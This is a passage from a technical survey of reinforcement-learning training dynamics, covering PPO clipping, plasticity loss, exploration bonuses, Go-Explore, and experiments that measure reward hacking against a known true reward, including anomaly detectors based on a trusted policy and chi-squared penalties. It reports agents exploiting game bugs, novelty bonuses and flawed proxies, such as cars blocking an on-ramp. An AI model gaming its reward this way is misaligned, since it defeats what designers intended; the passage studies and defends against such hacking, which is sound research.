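This version of PPO has no baseline, or equivalently a baseline of 0, which is below the reward of the second-best action. With an accurate value baseline, the second-best action would start to lose probability once the policy had nearly stopped choosing the −50 action. The example therefore shows what the clip can do when combined with a bad baseline. Wang and colleagues simulated this problem and one with continuous actions, starting from random policies, and about 30% of trials got trapped on an inferior action.

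Their remedy is to widen the clip for rare actions. They cap the KL divergence between the old and new policies at some limit, and let each action's probability move as far as that limit allows. If the limit is just large enough for an action at 50% to reach 60%, the ranges are as follows:

| Current probability | Highest under the usual clip | Highest under the KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
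| 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 2.4% |

A learner that had almost stopped finishing races could then recover much faster after sampling a single finish. It could also learn a rare, higher-reward shortcut just as quickly.

*Decaying Clipping Range in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) proposes shrinking the clip during training instead. That would slow recovery late in training. With a clip of 0.02, an action with 0.1% probability would need about 314 updates to reach 50%, compared with 34 at a clip of 0.2.

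Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared PPO's clipping with a KL penalty and also varied the learning rate. The task was a single choice among 100 actions. Half gave no reward, one gave an average reward of 1, and the others gave about 0.5. Clipped PPO got stuck on the 0.5 actions in about half the runs. When the learning rate was cut from 0.1 to 0.001, 15% of runs still got stuck. With a KL penalty on the distance from the previous policy, all 20 runs found the best action.

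One likely reason is that the KL penalty lets better actions grow faster. When the previous policy is the reference, the solution derived earlier multiplies each action's probability by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is its advantage, and then rescales. From a uniform start with $\beta = 1$, the factor before rescaling is about 2.1 for the best action and 1.3 for the actions with reward 0.5. Clipping instead removes the incentive to raise the probability of any of these actions beyond 1.2 times its previous value. Larger batches also fix the problem, but Hsu and colleagues point out that this doesn't scale to tasks with many situations, because the learner would have to sample every action in each one.

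### Plateaus caused by noisy updates

A learner can also stop improving because its policy changes too much. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, split PPO into an outer loop, where the policy collects a batch of experience, and an inner loop, where the optimiser makes many small updates on that batch. They treat each pass through the outer loop as one step of noisy gradient ascent, whose size is how far the policy moves between batches. If this step is too large for the amount of data in a batch, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it.

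The experiments used 512 simulated robots with different bodies and a variant of PPO that clips changes relative to a moving average of recent policies. The older this average, the smaller the outer step. With an average age of 8 gradient updates, the success rate levelled off early, although the gradients stayed large and the policy kept changing a lot between batches. With an age of 4,096, learning was too slow to finish within a billion steps of experience. An age of 256 avoided both problems. Varying the inner learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.003 did not prevent the early plateau at an age of 8. In ordinary PPO, a very loose clip caused the same plateau.

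The result most relevant to persistence comes from changing the age partway through training. Beukman and colleagues took learners that had levelled off with an age of 16 and continued training them with an age of 256. The learners immediately started improving again and caught up with those that had used 256 throughout. Switching from 256 to 16 made good learners drop to the lower plateau. So changing the update rule alone can get a learner off a plateau, at least when the policy hasn't collapsed onto one behaviour.

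This mechanism might explain an odd result from Jordan and colleagues. When they trained neural networks with PPO, the final entropy fell as the step size grew, then rose, and finally dropped at the cliff. At step sizes in the middle range, the learners may have kept switching between policies instead of settling on one, though neither paper tests this.

Beukman and colleagues mainly recommend collecting experience from more environments in parallel, which reduces the noise and shrinks the outer step. They advise keeping the learning rate and inner batch size fixed and making more inner updates. On five simulated robot-manipulation tasks, cutting the inner batch size from 98,304 samples back to 16,384 made PPO perform much better. On Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics puzzles, the standard set-up with 2,048 environments stopped improving after about five billion steps. With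 over a million environments on 128 GPUs, learners were still improving at a trillion steps.

These plateaus are cases of poor learning rather than shortcuts. The experiments use dense rewards, which give frequent feedback, and Beukman and colleagues leave tasks with sparse rewards or difficult exploration to future work.

### Adam's running averages

Most of these PPO experiments use Adam, whose memory of past gradients could matter after a reward changes. Adam keeps one running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At common settings, the first average replaces 10% of its content at each update and the second only 0.1%. If the gradients suddenly become much larger, the size of the $n$-th update after the jump, relative to a normal one, is about

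$$\frac{1-0.9^n}{\sqrt{1-0.999^n}}$$

The ratio peaks at about 6.6 after 12 updates. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) proposes resetting Adam's step counter each time PPO collects a new batch. Adam uses this counter to correct for its averages starting at zero. After a reset, this correction keeps updates near their normal size if the gradients jump, but makes the first update smaller than usual if they don't. Giving both averages the same decay rate $\beta$ also prevents the surge, because the ratio becomes $\sqrt{1-\beta^n}$, which never exceeds 1.

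Repairing the reward could cause this kind of jump, because a settled policy has very small gradients until the advantages change. Adam would then take unusually large steps just after the repair, which might move the policy away from the shortcut or commit it to some other poor behaviour.

### Loss of plasticity

A policy may get stuck because of what it samples or how far each update moves it, but the network itself may also become worse at learning. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity* and measure it by comparing a network that has trained on something else with a newly initialised one.

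Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO for ten rounds in grid mazes where blue jewels gave a reward of 1 and red jewels a reward of -1. Between rounds they either scrambled the input, replaced the 100 training mazes with new ones, or added 100 more mazes. With scrambled input or replaced mazes, a network that kept training did worse than one they reset completely before each round. The result for replaced mazes is surprising because the new mazes came from the same distribution and had the same rewards, so the network's skills should have carried over. When mazes were added, the network that kept training did better in training than the reset one but generalised worse to mazes it hadn't seen.

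Resetting only the network's final layer didn't solve the problem in any of the three conditions, and *plasticity injection*, which adds a fresh output layer and freezes the old one, was worse than doing nothing. Methods that pull all the weights back towards their initial distribution worked better. In *soft shrink and perturb*, the learner multiplies its weights by $1-10^{-6}$ after every gradient update and adds $10^{-6}$ times a new set of random weights. Ignoring the gradient updates and the added random weights, this shrinks each original weight to about 37% of its value after a million updates. Combining soft shrink and perturb with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, gave the best results. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also recommends starting with general regularisation, such as layer normalisation, and then trying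 soft resets.

Juliani and Ash also tested soft shrink and perturb on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hard to find. It raised the score of PPO with an exploration bonus, as did a penalty on moving away from the initial weights. They measured reward, not the behaviour that produced it, so the gains don't show whether either method helped learners leave a particular shortcut.

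A related idea is *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of early experience on what a network can learn later. Juliani and Ash trace the idea to research on off-policy learners, which can keep replaying their early experience. An on-policy learner discards old data, so early experience can persist only through the weights and the actions the policy keeps choosing. This may be part of why resetting the final layer, which had helped off-policy learners, didn't help PPO.

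A complete reset removes a shortcut along with everything else the learner has learned. The new learner is likely to find the shortcut again unless the designer has repaired the reward that favoured it.

Some of what looks like damage to the network may really be lost exploration. Policies for robots often draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu$ from the network and a spread $\sigma$. The gradient with respect to the mean is

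$$\nabla_\mu \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

A typical action lies about $\sigma$ from the mean, so the gradient's size is around $1/\sigma$. A Gaussian policy can therefore become unstable when it is nearly deterministic, whereas a softmax policy barely moves. In a test with one continuous action, Hsu and colleagues' clipped PPO quickly found a narrow region with high reward, then drifted out of it after about ten iterations. By then the policy's spread was so small that it was very unlikely to find the region again. PPO abandoned a good behaviour, so an unstable policy may leave a shortcut without moving to anything better.

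Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under mild conditions PPO's average gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of its objective at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the policy's actions. They also trained PPO on Slippery Ant, in which the floor's friction changes every two million steps. Standard PPO eventually collapsed. Giving Adam's two averages equal decay rates delayed the collapse, and adding an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small, prevented it. With the penalty, $\sigma$ also shrank less.

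To separate these effects, Grieco and colleagues scaled standard PPO's learning rate by $\sigma^2$. This prevented the collapse, but reward stagnated slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. When they instead forced standard PPO to follow the spread recorded in the runs with the L2 penalty, it did as well as those runs. Across 100 seeds, the final policies were equally good with the randomness switched off. This is good evidence that the L2 penalty helped mainly by preserving exploration. Grieco and colleagues conclude that the spread fully explains the success of such methods, which is too strong a conclusion from one benchmark. Juliani and Ash's mazes have discrete actions, so there is no Gaussian spread to preserve.

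In a second, more direct test of recovery, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, locked its first joint, and continued training the same policy. Resetting the spread to its initial value of 1 when they locked the joint restored enough randomness for the old network to solve the changed task within 100 iterations. Without the reset, the arm did much worse, even with a small entropy bonus. They then tested one policy per method on a real arm with 50 targets. The policy with the reset scored 0.045 on average, against about −0.01 for the others.

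### Repaired rewards, learned baselines and preferred shortcuts

The locked joint is the closest any of these studies comes to a repaired reward, but it changed what the arm could do. The other studies changed the friction, the mazes or the input. None of them changed the reward midway and timed the recovery. After a real repair, the old behaviour would still work as before but earn less. To separate damage to the network from a lack of exploration, an experimenter would have to compare the continuing learner with a fresh one, and with one that keeps its weights but has its randomness restored.

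The effect of the learned baseline is also largely untested. None of these experiments shifts the predictions of PPO's baseline network, the *critic*, up or down to see whether learners leave a poor policy. Chung and colleagues' multi-step experiments shifted exact baselines rather than learned ones.

None of the studies measures hacking, or tests an optimiser in a game or robot task with a shortcut known to earn more reward than the intended behaviour. They judge success by the reward the learner trains on, or by a success rate that corresponds to it. An experimenter could test for hacking in Jordan and colleagues' two-goal world by treating the near goal as the intended one. The small step sizes that reliably reached the far goal would then count as reliably hacking the reward, as with the relabelled bandit.

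## Experiments on exploration

Most of the experiments above changed how a learner uses its samples, whereas exploration methods change which samples it gets. They make the policy more random, add reward for unfamiliar situations, start episodes in new places or bring in data from another source. Each method can expose a stuck learner to a better behaviour, but several have also led learners to exploits that the researchers had never seen.

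### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus, with weight $\tau$ as before, rewards the policy for staying random. The learner knows its own action probabilities, so it can compute how to raise this bonus without trying anything. The bonus can therefore push up an action that the policy has stopped sampling, which the advantage term can't do. In the two-action race, where finishing has probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more than circling, the expected push on $\theta$ is

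$$p(1-p)\left[\Delta + \tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

With $p = 0.001$, a gap of 0.3 and a weight of 0.1, the bonus makes the gradient about 3.3 times larger. The gradient is still small because it is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so an entropy bonus is better at preventing a policy from collapsing than at reversing a collapse.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested whether an entropy bonus keeps a learner from settling on an inferior shortcut. The learner started in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, with a smaller reward in a second corner and a larger one in a third. They computed the gradient exactly, which ruled out sampling noise, but about 25% of random starting policies still ended up at the smaller reward. With an entropy bonus whose weight shrank during training, none did. We can't tell from this result how much the shrinking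 contributed, because it was tested together with the bonus.

To see why the bonus helped, they nudged a stuck policy's parameters in many random directions and measured the objective after each nudge. No direction improved the objective without the bonus, but many did with it. They also measured the objective along a straight line from the stuck policy's parameters to those of an optimal one. The objective dropped partway along the line, where the policies were poor. Adding the bonus and making the policies more random made the objective change smoothly along the line, and in some cases it rose all the way.

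The next experiments used simulated robots with Gaussian policies, whose entropy depends only on the spread of the actions, $\sigma$. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one, policies trained with a larger spread earned 2 to 8 times the final reward of policies trained with $\sigma = 0.1$. The best learning rate was ten times larger at $\sigma = 1$ than at $\sigma = 0.1$. But on Half-Cheetah, every spread led to about the same final reward, and increasing it barely changed the shape of the objective. Each setting had only five seeds, so the sizes of these effects are rough. The difference between robots is hard to predict because the physics of Hopper and Half-Cheetah are so similar.

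Ahmed and colleagues scored the robot policies with the randomness switched off. This is good practice because exploration noise alone can raise a success metric. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) found this effect with a simulated humanoid.

### Parameter noise

Noise can also go into the policy's parameters instead of its actions. A perturbed network behaves differently in a consistent way for a whole episode, while random actions tend to cancel out. Czworkowski, Hornish and Yasin (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Evolutionary Mutations*, add such noise to PPO only when the policy has nearly stopped changing. Their method, POEM, works as follows:

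1. Keep a moving average of the policy's past parameters.
2. After each PPO update, measure the KL divergence $d$ between the new policy and the policy given by that average.
3. If $d$ is below a threshold $\delta$, add Gaussian noise to every parameter. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma_{\min} + (\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})(\delta-d)/\delta$, so a policy that has stopped completely gets the most noise.
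4. Keep the noisy policy only if it has a lower training loss than the one it would replace.

The loss also includes a bonus for differing from the moving average, which applies all the time. Czworkowski and colleagues compared POEM with ordinary PPO on four standard control tasks:

| Task | POEM, mean reward | PPO, mean reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 640 | −611 | 0.0002 |
| MountainCar | 94 | −312 | <0.0001 |
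| BipedalWalker | 181 | 62 | 0.0495 |
| LunarLander | 242 | 211 | 0.078 |

MountainCar is the best example of a stuck learner. The car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. PPO failed in all 15 evaluation episodes, while POEM reached the goal consistently.

I'd put limited weight on these figures.

The paper gives the number of runs as 10 in some places and 15 in others, and it is unclear whether these are separate training runs or repeated tests of one trained policy. If they are repeated tests, the p-values are little evidence of whether a second training run would give similar results. Czworkowski and colleagues also don't report results for the bonus for being different without the mutations, so the mutations may not have caused the improvement.

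Step 4 limits how much POEM can help with a trap. POEM computes the loss from the batch the learner has just collected, so the loss contains no information about rewards the learner has never reached. If every episode in the batch failed in the same way, a mutation passes the test mostly by making the policy more random or more different. The trigger also can't distinguish a learner stuck on a shortcut from one that has settled on the intended behaviour.

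### Novelty and prediction-error bonuses

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the player has to climb ladders, jump onto a pole and avoid an enemy before earning the first reward. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a learner that explored by taking occasional random actions and still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

A novelty bonus gives such a learner something to follow before it finds any reward. A common version adds $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to the reward, where $N(s)$ is the number of earlier visits to situation $s$. Most screens in a video game never repeat exactly, so researchers estimate the count or use a prediction error instead. In *random network distillation*, a second network $\hat f$ learns to imitate a fixed, randomly initialised network $f$, and the bonus is

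$$\beta\,\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s)\rVert^2$$

The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the second network trains on them.

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a count-based bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level after 50 million frames, while the same agent without the bonus had seen two. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* describes how an agent escaped after getting stuck at one end of an area. The novelty value of the other end slowly rose while the agent was stuck, and after a few episodes it turned around and explored further.

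### The noisy-TV problem

A novelty bonus works only if it runs out as the agent revisits the same states. Dharna and colleagues describe how this failed in Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game in which an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it gets a significant reward. The agent's designer, Whidden, stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded any new screen that differed from all of them by more than a threshold.

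At first the bonus helped the agent leave the starting room. The agent then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. Their changing combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, which earned the bonus much more easily than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold so that the animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. If the threshold were too high, a new street that resembles an old one would also stop counting as new.

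Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an imagined television that shows endless static. For a bonus based on predicting the next observation, the cause is easy to write down. If that observation has an average $m$ and random variation with variance $v$, a prediction $g$ has an expected squared error of

$$(g-m)^2 + v$$

Training can remove the first term but not the second, so the bonus stays at $v$ or above no matter how often the learner watches. A small bonus at every step can add up to more than a large bonus collected once. Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because its target is a fixed function of the current screen, with nothing random to predict. But if the noise keeps producing unfamiliar screens, the error can stay high for a long time.

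Whidden judged that watching the flowers satisfied the objective better than going on a journey, though he gives no figures to confirm this. If he is right, watching the flowers was a reward-preferred shortcut under the game reward plus the bonus. The shortcut didn't exist until he added the bonus. Unlike potential-based shaping, a novelty bonus isn't guaranteed to avoid creating new preferred shortcuts. If the bonus fades everywhere, the learner eventually returns to the original objective, but noise keeps it from fading.

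### Returning to saved states

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) proposes two reasons why exploration with novelty bonuses stalls even without noise. The first is *detachment*. Suppose a learner starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, and then happens to switch to the eastern one. By the time it has finished there, it has used up the bonus along the path into the western maze and may have forgotten how to get back to the unexplored half. The second is *derailment*, in which the learner tries to return to a promising place but its random exploratory actions knock it off course.

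Go-Explore avoids both by storing the places it has reached:

1. Group similar situations into cells. In one version, a cell is the game screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey.
2. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring those that look promising, for example because the search has rarely visited them.
3. Restore the simulator to the saved state, without any exploration on the way.
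4. Take random actions from there.
5. Add any new cells to the archive. If the search has found a better route to an old cell, replace the stored one.

The search produces recorded routes but no policy, so Ecoffet and colleagues train one with PPO, starting near the end of a successful route and moving the starting point back whenever the policy matches the recorded score. Similar starting points helped Popov and colleagues train an arm to stack bricks, but here the search finds the routes itself.

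On *Montezuma's Revenge*, 57 of Go-Explore's 100 searches solved the first level. The final policies scored 43,763 on average, compared with about 11,500 for the best methods using novelty bonuses. The comparison isn't quite even, because Go-Explore searched a deterministic version of the game whose state it could restore at any time. The game included randomness only when the final policies were trained and tested.

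*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm, where the contrast with PPO is clearer. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a chosen shelf, and earned a reward only when the object arrived. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a count-based bonus found none either, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. It never learned to grasp reliably, even though touching the object earned it a bonus. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials.

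The same search also found a bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*. After a specific sequence of actions in the treasure room, the game fails to move the player to the next level, and gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 searches that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered those routes out before training any policies. Searches that had access to the level number favoured cells in the highest level reached so far, which reduced the time they spent on the bug without changing the score.

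*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a method that runs a population of simulated players, each acting at random for a few steps at a time. When a player dies, it restarts from the state of the surviving player with the most reward. Ties are broken by choosing the state with the largest random-network-distillation error, a measure of novelty. The search failed to complete the first level when it picked the survivor at random instead, so the novelty measure was essential.

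The search found that a player who jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key and earns a reward. The key later reappears in the first room, so the player can repeat this forever. Mhammedi and Cohan report that this loop keeps the search in the same level and prevents further exploration. This happens because their selection rule uses novelty only to choose among players with equal reward, so a player who keeps collecting points is always selected over one who has reached a new room. They had to write a detector that recognises the room and the jump on screen and flags the reward.

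### Mixing in expert data

A learner can also train on actions that someone else chose. In outline, the update adds a second sum over stored expert actions to the usual policy gradient $g$:

$$g + \lambda_{\text{expert}}\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{expert data}} A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the estimated advantage, and $\lambda_{\text{expert}}$ is the weight on the expert data. An action that the policy never takes now contributes its own term, which removes the limitation of on-policy learning described at the start.

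*Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) used up to 14 expert trajectories in this way. In some test games, the policies exploited an unreported bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* and scored more than 100,000 points, with a maximum of 804,900. The researchers left those games out of the average. If the experts also didn't know about the bug, the demonstrations brought the learner to a part of the game where it could find the exploit, but didn't contain the exploit itself.

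### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps many policies instead of one. The designer chooses some measures of behaviour, such as the share of time each foot touches the ground, and divides their range into cells. The algorithm creates variations of its stored policies, runs them, and keeps a new policy if its cell is empty or if it earns more reward than the policy already there. A clumsy gait can then survive long enough to develop into a good one, even if a gait in another cell earns more. Dharna and colleagues describe this reasoning but give no figures for how often the search frees a stuck learner.

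Batra and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they used PPGA, a quality-diversity method, to find different ways for a simulated humanoid to walk. Such tasks usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps the penalties from thrashing on the ground from obscuring the good steps that came earlier. The team removed the cutoff to see what PPGA would find, assuming that no gait could have zero foot contact. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely using either foot. In an earlier quality-diversity search, a six-legged robot had learned a similar trick by flipping onto its back.

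It is unclear from the account whether sliding earned more than walking, but PPGA would have kept the sliding policy either way because it was the best in its cell. It also kept the walking gaits, which were in other cells. A designer can pick a walking gait from such an archive, whereas a learner with a single policy tends to end up with whichever behaviour earns more. Removing the cutoff mattered as much as the search, because exploration could not have produced a long slide if episodes had ended at the fall.

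### Exploration schedules and the three situations

An exploration method does not distinguish the rare behaviours the designer wants from those the designer doesn't want. If a behaviour occurs in one episode in a million and training lasts 100,000 episodes, the learner has about a 10% chance of sampling it. If exploration makes the behaviour ten times as common, the chance rises to 63%. The increase is welcome if the learner is stuck on an inferior shortcut and the rare behaviour is finishing the race, but not if the learner already finishes and the rare behaviour is a loop in a lagoon that earns more reward. The hallucinated Oracle in NetHack was an unwanted behaviour of this kind, and the researchers attributed its discovery to deeper exploration.

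Exploration also can't find a solution that doesn't exist. Bora tried to train a humanoid to lift one leg by following a reference motion that would have made it fall, because its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot. None of seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration produced the lift. The study used only one training seed, but a static calculation was enough to show that the reference motion was unbalanced.

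Designers often reduce exploration over time, for example by setting the entropy weight to $\tau_t = \tau_0(1-t/T)$ in a run of $T$ updates. This works well against an inferior shortcut if the learner finds the better behaviour before the weight gets small. In the original toy race, the best policy's finishing rate rises from 47% of episodes at a weight of 1 to the 95% reported earlier at a weight of 0.1. When circling earns 1.2, the same schedule removes the intended behaviour. The best policy's finishing rate then falls from 39% to 12% over that range, and to 0.1% at a weight of 0.03.

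A schedule can still reduce the chance of finding a rare preferred shortcut. If the tenfold increase in the example above fades linearly over the run, the chance of at least one sample is 42% instead of 63%. One sample may also have little effect, because an on-policy learner with a small step size makes the shortcut only slightly more likely and then discards the data. If exploration ends soon afterwards, the learner may never sample the shortcut again. Go-Explore lacks this protection because its archive keeps a high-scoring route after a single visit.

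How quickly a policy recovers after its reward is repaired depends on how much exploration remains at the time of the repair. Suppose the designer cuts the reward for circling from 1.2 to 0.7 while the entropy weight is 0.1, and then switches the entropy bonus off. Ignoring drift, the expected plain gradient with a step size of 1 needs about 38 updates to bring finishing back to half of all episodes. If the weight had already fallen to 0.03, recovery would take about 2,700 updates. A designer who repairs the reward late should therefore restart the entropy schedule, much as Grieco and colleagues restored their arm's randomness when they locked its joint.

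Novelty bonuses also need to be restarted after the reward is repaired. If the learner finished 10,000 races early in training and has circled a million times since, a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ gives 0.01 for finishing and 0.001 for circling, which is a weak incentive to return to finishing. Resetting the counts would restore the bonus for both. An archive may still contain a route to the finish line, and the designer can recalculate that route's score under the repaired reward. These are predictions from the formulas, since none of the exploration experiments repaired a reward partway through training.

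Making an agent explore again can also lead it to other exploits. Researchers had used *Montezuma's Revenge* to test exploration for about ten years, and already knew to filter out the treasure-room bug, when Mhammedi and Cohan's search found a different bug, which involves the key.

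## Experiments that measure hacking against a known true reward

To count hacks, an experimenter has to know the true reward and keep it from the learner. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in four simulated tasks. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained learners on them, and scored every policy on the true reward as well.

In the traffic task, the learner drives a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID task, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules. It also flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and doses insulin for a simulated diabetic. The main experiment varied the number of network parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

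| Task and algorithm | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PPO) | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic (PPO) | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic (PPO) | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic (PPO) | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID (PPO) | Penalises health costs too little | No |
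| COVID (PPO) | Ignores political costs | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid (IMPALA) | Penalises jerky movement too little | No |
| Riverraid (IMPALA) | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Glucose (SAC, off-policy) | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt drops *phase transitions*, because the policy switches to different behaviour once the network passes a certain size. The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp, where small networks let their cars merge, which slows the traffic a little, and large networks stop their cars on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and all 20 slow to 25 metres per second, that is also the average speed. If it stops and the others continue at 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the car on the ramp never arrives.

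Blocking the ramp earns more proxy reward than merging, so it is a reward-preferred shortcut. The small networks avoided it only because they were worse at maximising the proxy. A designer could limit hacking by using a small network, but would need the true reward to choose the right size.

Three further experiments varied other aspects of the learner's ability. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This experiment used the proxy that penalises jerky movement too little. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward with that proxy, so a proxy that looks safe in one test can fail in another. In the traffic task, letting the cars choose their acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Giving the COVID policy more test results slightly lowered the true reward, again with a similar proxy reward.

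Some hacks also don't show up in the averages. With the shooting penalty, larger networks generally flew better and scored more points, so the table lists no drop. But some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting.

Which behaviour counts as a hack depends on which objective the experimenter treats as the true reward. In the glucose task, the true reward is the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger networks reduced health risk, which was the proxy, but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Later studies of the same simulator use health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

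Pan and colleagues also checked whether hacking occurs only when the proxy is a poor match for the true reward. Across 30 runs of a policy, the two rewards usually had a clear positive correlation, even when training on the proxy lowered the true reward. This correlation only measures how the rewards vary together across one policy's runs, so it can be positive even if the true reward is low in all of them.

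### Detecting a policy that hacks

Since the true reward can drop without warning, Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could find the bad policies without access to that reward. The detector gets a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the suspect policy and regularly measures the distance between that policy's action probabilities and the trusted policy's in the same situation. The anomaly score is the average or range of these distances.

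The table gives the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. Both detectors use the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
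| Merging, speed measured in one place | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political costs ignored | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

A third detector, which averaged a different distance, scored 45.2% on the COVID task, slightly worse than guessing. No detector did well on every task, and a designer who doesn't know the flaw can't tell which to use.

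The samples are also tiny. With seven problematic and three acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to rank, so misranking one pair lowers the AUROC by almost 5 percentage points. The other reported measure, the F-1 score, is higher when a detector catches more of the problematic policies and raises fewer false alarms. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

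### Penalising visited states

A trusted policy can also guide training. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, assumes that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under some familiar behaviour. It calls a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Unlike a definition that covers all policies, this lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. Hacking means getting less true reward than the base policy.

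The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $P$ and $T$ be the proxy and true rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. If their correlation is $r$, we can write

$$P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;W$$

where $W$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and is uncorrelated with $T$. A new policy $\pi$ can raise $P$ by raising $T$, which is what the designer wants, or by raising $W$, which is hacking. How far it can raise $W$ depends on how much its behaviour differs from the base policy's. The relevant measure is the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence between their occupancy measures $\mu$, the lists of visits used in the early-stopping rule:

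$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of $W$ under $\pi$ to at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has a higher true reward than the base policy. The designer can therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

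We can apply this bound to the toy race in which circling gives a proxy reward of 1.2 and the true reward counts only finishing. The base policy is the reference policy from the KL example, which finishes in half of its episodes and circles in one in a thousand. Under this policy, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.997, yet the policy with the highest proxy reward always circles. The bound on the change in true reward is 0.92 standard deviations for always finishing and −1.00 for always circling, while the actual changes are 1 and −1. Training on the bound would therefore favour finishing.

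### Comparison with ordinary KL penalties

The KL penalties described earlier compare action probabilities in each situation, but small differences can add up over a long task. Suppose a boat has a 0.01% chance per step of steering into the lagoon under the base policy and a 1% chance under the new one, and that both policies circle once inside. Their action probabilities differ by at most one percentage point, but after 100 steps the new policy is in the lagoon in 63% of episodes, compared with 1% for the base policy. A penalty on visited states measures this difference directly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee like the one above.

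The $\chi^2$ divergence also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy more heavily than KL does. If the base policy circles in one episode in a thousand, a policy that always circles has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 32. If the base policy circles in one episode in a million, the KL divergence only doubles to 13.8, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises to 1,000.

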